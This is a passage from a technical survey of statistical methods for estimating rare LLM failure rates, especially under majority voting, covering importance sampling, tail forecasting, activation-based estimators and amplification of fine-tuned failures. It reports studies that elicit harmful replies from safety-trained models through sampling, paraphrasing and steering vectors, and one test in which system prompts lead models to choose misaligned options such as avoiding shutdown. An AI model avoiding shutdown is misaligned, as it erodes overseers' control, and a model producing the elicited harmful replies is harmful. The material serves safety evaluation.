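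*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) instead proposes ignoring the part of the space where the weights are large, assuming that this part contributes little. In the paper's numerical examples, this method does significantly better than the defensive mixture. The assumption is risky for vote failures, because undiscovered failures would be in the ignored part and the estimate would be too low by an unknown amount.

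Kim and colleagues reported a gain only when at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference value, to guard against intervals that were too narrow. A method with a true coverage of 95% would still pass this coverage check about 12% of the time. Among the settings that passed, they reported the gains for those with the narrowest intervals.

An evaluator who uses the method for its intended purpose has no reference value to check the estimate against. They must then choose the sample sizes in advance, and may get a smaller gain than the published one or a less reliable interval. Comparing several runs would reveal part of the problem, but not failures that all the runs miss.

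### What the gains count

Kim and colleagues measure their gains in numbers of inputs. Both sampling methods use the same K, so the gain at a given K is the same in model calls, but comparisons across K change because each input takes K calls. On Qwen's remora template, a 1% relative standard error would take about 6.7 million uniform inputs at K = 4 and 16.3 million at K = 16. With the reported gains, these fall to about 1.8 million and 1.0 million inputs, or 7.2 million and 15.9 million calls. The larger vote therefore still takes about twice as many calls, despite its larger gain.

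An evaluator can stop a vote as soon as its outcome is certain. In a vote of 16, nine right answers guarantee success. On an input that the model nearly always gets right, stopping there usually saves 7 of the 16 calls, or 44%.

The count also assumes that the final estimate can reuse inputs from the ten learning rounds, so the total is the larger of the learning and estimation samples rather than their sum. Reuse keeps the estimate unbiased if each input is weighted using the proposal from its own round, because that proposal is fixed before the round's inputs are drawn. The published estimation step instead divides by each input's probability under the final proposal, which gives the wrong weights to inputs from earlier rounds.

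Multiple importance sampling combines samples from several proposals. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) shows how to choose the share of samples to draw from each proposal. One of its methods reduces to the popular *balance heuristic*, which weights each input by P divided by the average of all the proposals used. The paper's analysis assumes a fixed list of proposals, but here each proposal depends on the failures found earlier, so an evaluator should check the balance heuristic by simulation before relying on it.

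### Inputs without a template

The algorithm needs a parameterised input space and a way to compute the right answer for any input in it. The templates provide both, but their input spaces are small enough that an evaluator can run every input. The method would save the most computation on spaces too large to enumerate, where nobody can check the interval against the result of running every input.

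Importance sampling partly answers the objection that real questions are not uniformly distributed. If users ask about some numbers more often than others, replacing P with their distribution P′ in the weights gives an estimate of the failure rate for those users from the votes already collected. Hesterberg considers importance sampling especially valuable when one simulation has to serve several target distributions. The estimate will be imprecise if P′ favours inputs that the proposal rarely drew, and it cannot cover questions outside the template.

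*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a template-free method for evaluating a model on an existing benchmark. The method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be informative, chooses questions adaptively within a fixed budget, and corrects for the uneven selection so that the confidence intervals stay valid. It estimates the model's accuracy on that fixed set of questions, so a benchmark of a few thousand questions can't show a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, however the evaluator selects from it.

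A large log of real prompts could serve as the input space. The evaluator would train a classifier to predict failures, sample prompts with high scores more often, and correct for this with the usual importance weights. The survey of black-box safety validation includes classification-based importance sampling among its methods. The evaluator would need correct answers only for the sampled prompts, but an expert would have to supply them, and errors in those labels would matter as much as they do under uniform sampling.

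Kim and colleagues leave safety guardrails, production code, and medical and legal questions to future work, and they tested only small models because of the cost. Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors persist as models grow, while variable ones disappear. This suggests that a larger model's failures would be more concentrated, which would increase the gain. The failures would also be rarer, so the first one would take longer to find.

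## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Importance sampling over inputs can't start until at least one vote fails. If none does, the evaluator has only the zero-failure bound, an upper limit of about 3/N. Several recent methods try to estimate probabilities below 1/N, where a sample usually contains no failures. They use information that a failure count ignores, such as how close each input came to failing or the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

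The experiments described in this section tested these methods on single outputs, such as one harmful reply or one unlikely token, without taking a majority vote. Kim and colleagues did also test their importance sampling on simulated votes. To see what the other methods offer for voted answers, we first need to know how single errors lead to vote failures.

### From single errors to vote failures

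When e is small, K is even and ties count as failures, votes with exactly K/2 wrong answers account for nearly all of the failure probability:

v_K ≈ C(K, K/2) · e^(K/2)

At K = 16 this is 12,870 · e⁸. The table gives the exact probabilities and, for each value of e, the share of inputs with that value that would produce a vote failure rate of 10⁻⁵ if the vote never failed on any other input.

| e(x) | Failure probability at K = 16 | Share of inputs that gives μ₁₆ = 10⁻⁵ |
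|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | Not possible |
| 0.05 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Not possible |
| 0.1 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.70% | 0.14% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 0.0035% |
| 0.9 | 99.9994% | 0.001% |

If a model had a 1% chance of getting each input wrong on any call, a vote of 16 would fail on about one input in a trillion. The vote failure rate at K = 16 therefore depends on how many inputs have e above roughly 0.2, and especially on how many have e near or above 1/2, where adding votes stops helping. Inputs with very small e matter only when the vote has few calls.

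The conversion also magnifies errors. If an evaluator's estimate of a small e is half the true value, the resulting v₁₆ is 256 times too low. The formula also assumes that the calls are independent. A server fault that corrupted all 16 calls of one vote in 100,000 would produce a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ no matter how small e was.

### Forecasting the tail of e(x)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how elicitation probabilities are distributed across queries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled output shows some unwanted behaviour, which is e(x) when the behaviour is a wrong answer. The aim is to estimate the highest elicitation probabilities among, say, 90,000 queries after testing only 900.

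Their method assumes that the upper tail follows a pattern from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score.
4. Extend the line to scores higher than any observed.

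Rewriting the line in terms of e gives the share of inputs above any threshold τ:

share of inputs with e(x) > τ = A · (ln(1/τ))^c

where A and c are positive constants set by the fit. At τ = 1/2, this share is the strict-majority floor, apart from inputs exactly at 1/2. Jones and colleagues call it the behaviour frequency and don't connect it to voting.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tested inputs have e above 0.1, one has e above 0.3, and none has e above 1/2. A line through the points at 0.1 and 0.3 gives c = 3.55 and a forecast that 0.014% of inputs, or one in 7,100, have e above 1/2. Applying the vote formula to the whole forecast tail gives a failure rate of about 0.036% at K = 16. This is about two and a half times the 0.014% floor, because inputs with e between 0.2 and 0.5 outnumber those above 1/2 and still fail fairly often.

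Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly scored queries with quantities that can be calculated in one pass through the model, such as the probability of a revealing keyword. For thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, and samples too small to be expected to contain the behaviour, the forecast frequencies were off by a factor of about 7 on average with 100 queries and 6 with 1,000. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

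Their test closest to majority voting used two-option questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), generating 100,000 versions. Using samples in which no prompt gave the misaligned option a probability above 1/2, they forecast how often a prompt would do so. A large vote would return the misaligned option on exactly the prompts that exceed 1/2. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

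These errors are large, but an estimate that is off by a factor of 11 can still distinguish a floor of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁶. The number of model calls is a bigger obstacle for answers that follow a chain of reasoning, because the evaluator has to measure e(x) by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs for each query, and at that rate the 1,000 inputs in the example would take 100,000 calls. The same number of calls would be enough for 6,250 fresh votes of 16, which would produce about two failures on average. To reduce the number of calls, Jones and colleagues suggest that evaluators stop sampling queries that are unlikely to end up among the ten highest.

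The forecast is too low when the worst inputs form a separate group that the sample missed. A sample of 1,000 from the invented population usually contains no hard input. The highest values of e would then all be 0.1, giving no sign of the 0.05% of inputs with e = 0.9. In a real case, a sample of 1,000 inputs from the fruit template would miss the one pair of numbers behind Gemini's failures 16% of the time. In the tests on dangerous substances, the forecasts of the single worst query were too low 34% of the time.

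### Low-probability estimation and the voting floor

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the general problem of estimating how often a model's output has some property when random sampling would probably never show it. Their models always pick the most likely token, so repeated calls on one input give the same output and only the inputs are random. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions in which every token is drawn independently, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They estimated the probability that a model would output a particular next token, for tokens where this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

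A vote would be pointless in this setting, but the estimated quantity is closely related to the voting floor. If an answer is a single token, a plurality vote with unlimited K and a single call at temperature 0 both return the most probable token. The share of inputs on which the temperature-0 answer is wrong therefore equals the plurality floor, apart from exact ties. An evaluator could estimate the floor for one-token answers with one call per input instead of K. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because picking the most likely token at each step may not produce the most probable final answer.

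Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method, each with a budget of 65,536 model calls:

- Importance sampling draws inputs that favour the target token and reweights them. One version changes the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens.
- Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it calculates the score of each possible next token. The main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token.

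The estimates were checked against 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method that recombines activations, and both did better than plain sampling. The rarest targets would occur only about four times in the reference sample.

Importance sampling returns zero, an underestimate, when it finds no input that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Recombining activations avoids zero estimates, but it assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent when they are only uncorrelated.

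### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

The choice of error measure can change which of these methods looks best. Squared error is nearly useless for rare events. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, an estimate of zero has the same squared error as an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, although the first implies that failures never happen and the second is off by a factor of two.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate and equals r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite cost, so they adjusted each method's outputs before scoring, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose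 a loss that stays finite. For a true rate μ and an estimate μ̂, it is

∫ (t − μ)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂

multiplied by a weight that makes errors at different rates comparable. The small shift ε keeps the cost of a zero estimate finite, and α sets the relative cost of errors in the two directions. With α above 1.5, underestimates cost more. With α = 2 and ε equal to a hundredth of the true rate, an estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one ten times too low costs 6.0, and zero costs 95. The loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its honest probability.

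Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator that starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. In each round, it discards the vectors that score below a threshold, copies the others, moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold, and then raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the survival rates. For example, if half of the population survives each of 17 rounds, the estimate is 0.5¹⁷, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

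On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this estimator did better than recombined activations for two of the three models when α was 1.5, and about equally well for the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. The stepwise estimator can be far too low when real activations have heavier tails than the distribution it fits to them, as happened with the hexadecimal strings. An evaluator certifying a vote failure rate would usually prefer the loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, since underestimates make an unreliable system look reliable.

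### Rare outputs on one input

Other recent work fixes the input and estimates the probability of a rare output on it. When that output is a wrong answer, this probability is e(x). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that many inputs can produce such rare outputs. They sent five safety-trained models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

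Importance sampling over replies, instead of inputs, gives an estimate of each probability. The proposal is an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding to its internal activations a vector that pushes it towards harmful replies. Mixing the two models' token probabilities, or switching back to the original after the first few tokens, can keep the proposal close to the original. The cross-entropy method chooses these settings, and the usual importance weights correct for the change of model.

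With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. The comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it underestimates the failure probability if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful reply the original model would give.

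Small changes in wording moved these probabilities by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was about 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in one of 25 paraphrases. If the model replied 16 times, a majority of the replies would practically never be harmful with the original wording, but at least half would be harmful about 5% of the time with the paraphrase. An input distribution that contains only one wording of each question can miss such cases.

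Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable. They split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had versions in both parts, which makes this easier than a test on new requests.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an unsafe model. Their method runs many replies side by side:

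1. Start N empty replies, each with weight 1/N, and let the original model extend them all by a few tokens.
2. Sort the partial replies into groups with similar prospects of ending in the rare event, using the model's activations early on and a harmfulness score later.
3. Give each group about the same number of replies by copying some and dropping others, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
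4. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the rare event.

Copying and dropping leaves each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its variance depends heavily on the grouping. In a test with a small story-writing model, the probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, estimated from a million direct samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the best grouping gave an average estimate of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. Direct sampling would need about twice as many samples to match that standard deviation. With random groups, about nine runs in ten returned zero, so an evaluator with only one run would usually have concluded that the event never happens.

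Three tests on Llama-3.1-8B compared estimates from 1,024 samples with direct counts from 10,000 samples, which gave probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The best version of the weighted ensemble averaged 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31% over five runs. Angell and colleagues' method averaged 1.8%, 2.1% and 0.57%, which is less accurate than their own tests suggest. Plain sampling with 1,024 replies would have had standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points on the two more common events, no worse than the weighted ensemble's spread of 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted ensemble improved on plain sampling only for the rarest event.

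The weighted ensemble does have an advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. Its replies come from the original model, so the evaluator can rescore them without bias. In one test that lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, its best estimate was 1% below the direct count. Estimates from two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low because those methods had concentrated on replies that met the old definition.

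### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) considers a model fine-tuned to avoid a particular failure. In its main example, the model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test.

The fine-tuning has changed the model's token probabilities, so reversing the change should bring the failure back. For a base model M and a fine-tuned model N, ALE samples each token from a distribution proportional to

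p_M · (p_M/p_N)^α

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the base model, and larger values make the failure more common. ALE chooses α by measuring how far unlabelled outputs drift from the base model, stopping before the failure rate levels off. It then labels one batch of about 1,000 outputs at that α.

The batch gives both a failure rate and the slope of the log failure rate at the α where it was sampled. The slope is the average, over the failures in the batch, of how fast each failing output's log-probability changes with α. A straight line with this slope extends the log rate back to the fine-tuned model. In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated rate at α = −1 would be 0.12 · exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 10⁻⁵. A slope 10% too steep would make that estimate about 2.5 times too low.

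With Qwen3-8B, estimates for 37 of 41 targets were within a factor of three of an independent direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same batch by ordinary importance sampling. The table shows some results for function-writing tasks, as ratios of estimate to direct count. Coverage is the share of real failures whose code also appeared among the amplified batch's failures.

| Failure rate (direct count) | Coverage | Slope method | Reweighting |
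|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 2.9 × 10⁻² | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Reweighting only counts failures in the batch, so its estimate can be almost 80 times too low when the amplified model fails in different ways from the real one. The evaluator can't detect this error without the direct count. The slope method is less sensitive to missing failures, but it underestimates the failure rate if the log rate falls more slowly between the chosen α and the real model than it does at α.

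All of these rates are too small to matter for a large vote. Even the most common failure in the table, at 2.9% of outputs, would reach half of a vote of 16 only about five times in a billion. Inputs that fail often enough to affect the vote need no special method, since 40 ordinary calls on an input with e = 0.3 give 12 wrong answers on average. Such inputs are hard to find, and single-input methods don't help find them.

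### Choosing which inputs to run again

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, study how to find risky inputs. They sampled two small models five times on each of the 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe reply to 4,923 of them. In a separate run with 150 samples per prompt, it gave at least one unsafe reply to 790 of these apparently safe prompts. The share of all replies that were unsafe hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%.

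They trained a classifier on the five-sample results to predict unsafe replies from a prompt's text, then used it to rank the apparently safe prompts by risk. Of the tenth ranked riskiest for Qwen, 41% later produced an unsafe reply, compared with 16% of all apparently safe prompts. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. Ranking Qwen's prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well.

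This way of finding failures doesn't measure how common they are. The 41% applies to prompts chosen because they looked risky, and about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating failure rates among the selected prompts as rates for the whole population. The labels also limit precision, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 replies.

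An evaluator of majority voting should spend the extra calls on inputs that have already produced a wrong answer, because inputs on which voting is likely to fail rarely appear safe. An input with a per-call error rate of e = 1/2 gives five right answers in a row only 3% of the time, and one with e = 0.9 does so once in 100,000 times. Most hidden failures of the kind that Broadwater and Broadwater found come from prompts with a small e, which a vote of 16 would get right.

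This search can also yield an unbiased estimate of μ_K if the evaluator samples the remaining inputs at random with a known probability. Suppose the evaluator makes two calls on every input, then completes the vote of 16 on every input that got at least one wrong answer and on a random 5% of the others. Each failure in the random 5% counts 20 times, to represent the inputs that were skipped.

In the invented population, this takes about 2.8 calls per input instead of 16. The variance per input rises by about 19%, because 1% of the hard inputs give two right answers, and any of these that are then selected count 20 times. The same precision therefore takes about a fifth of the calls, but no fewer inputs.
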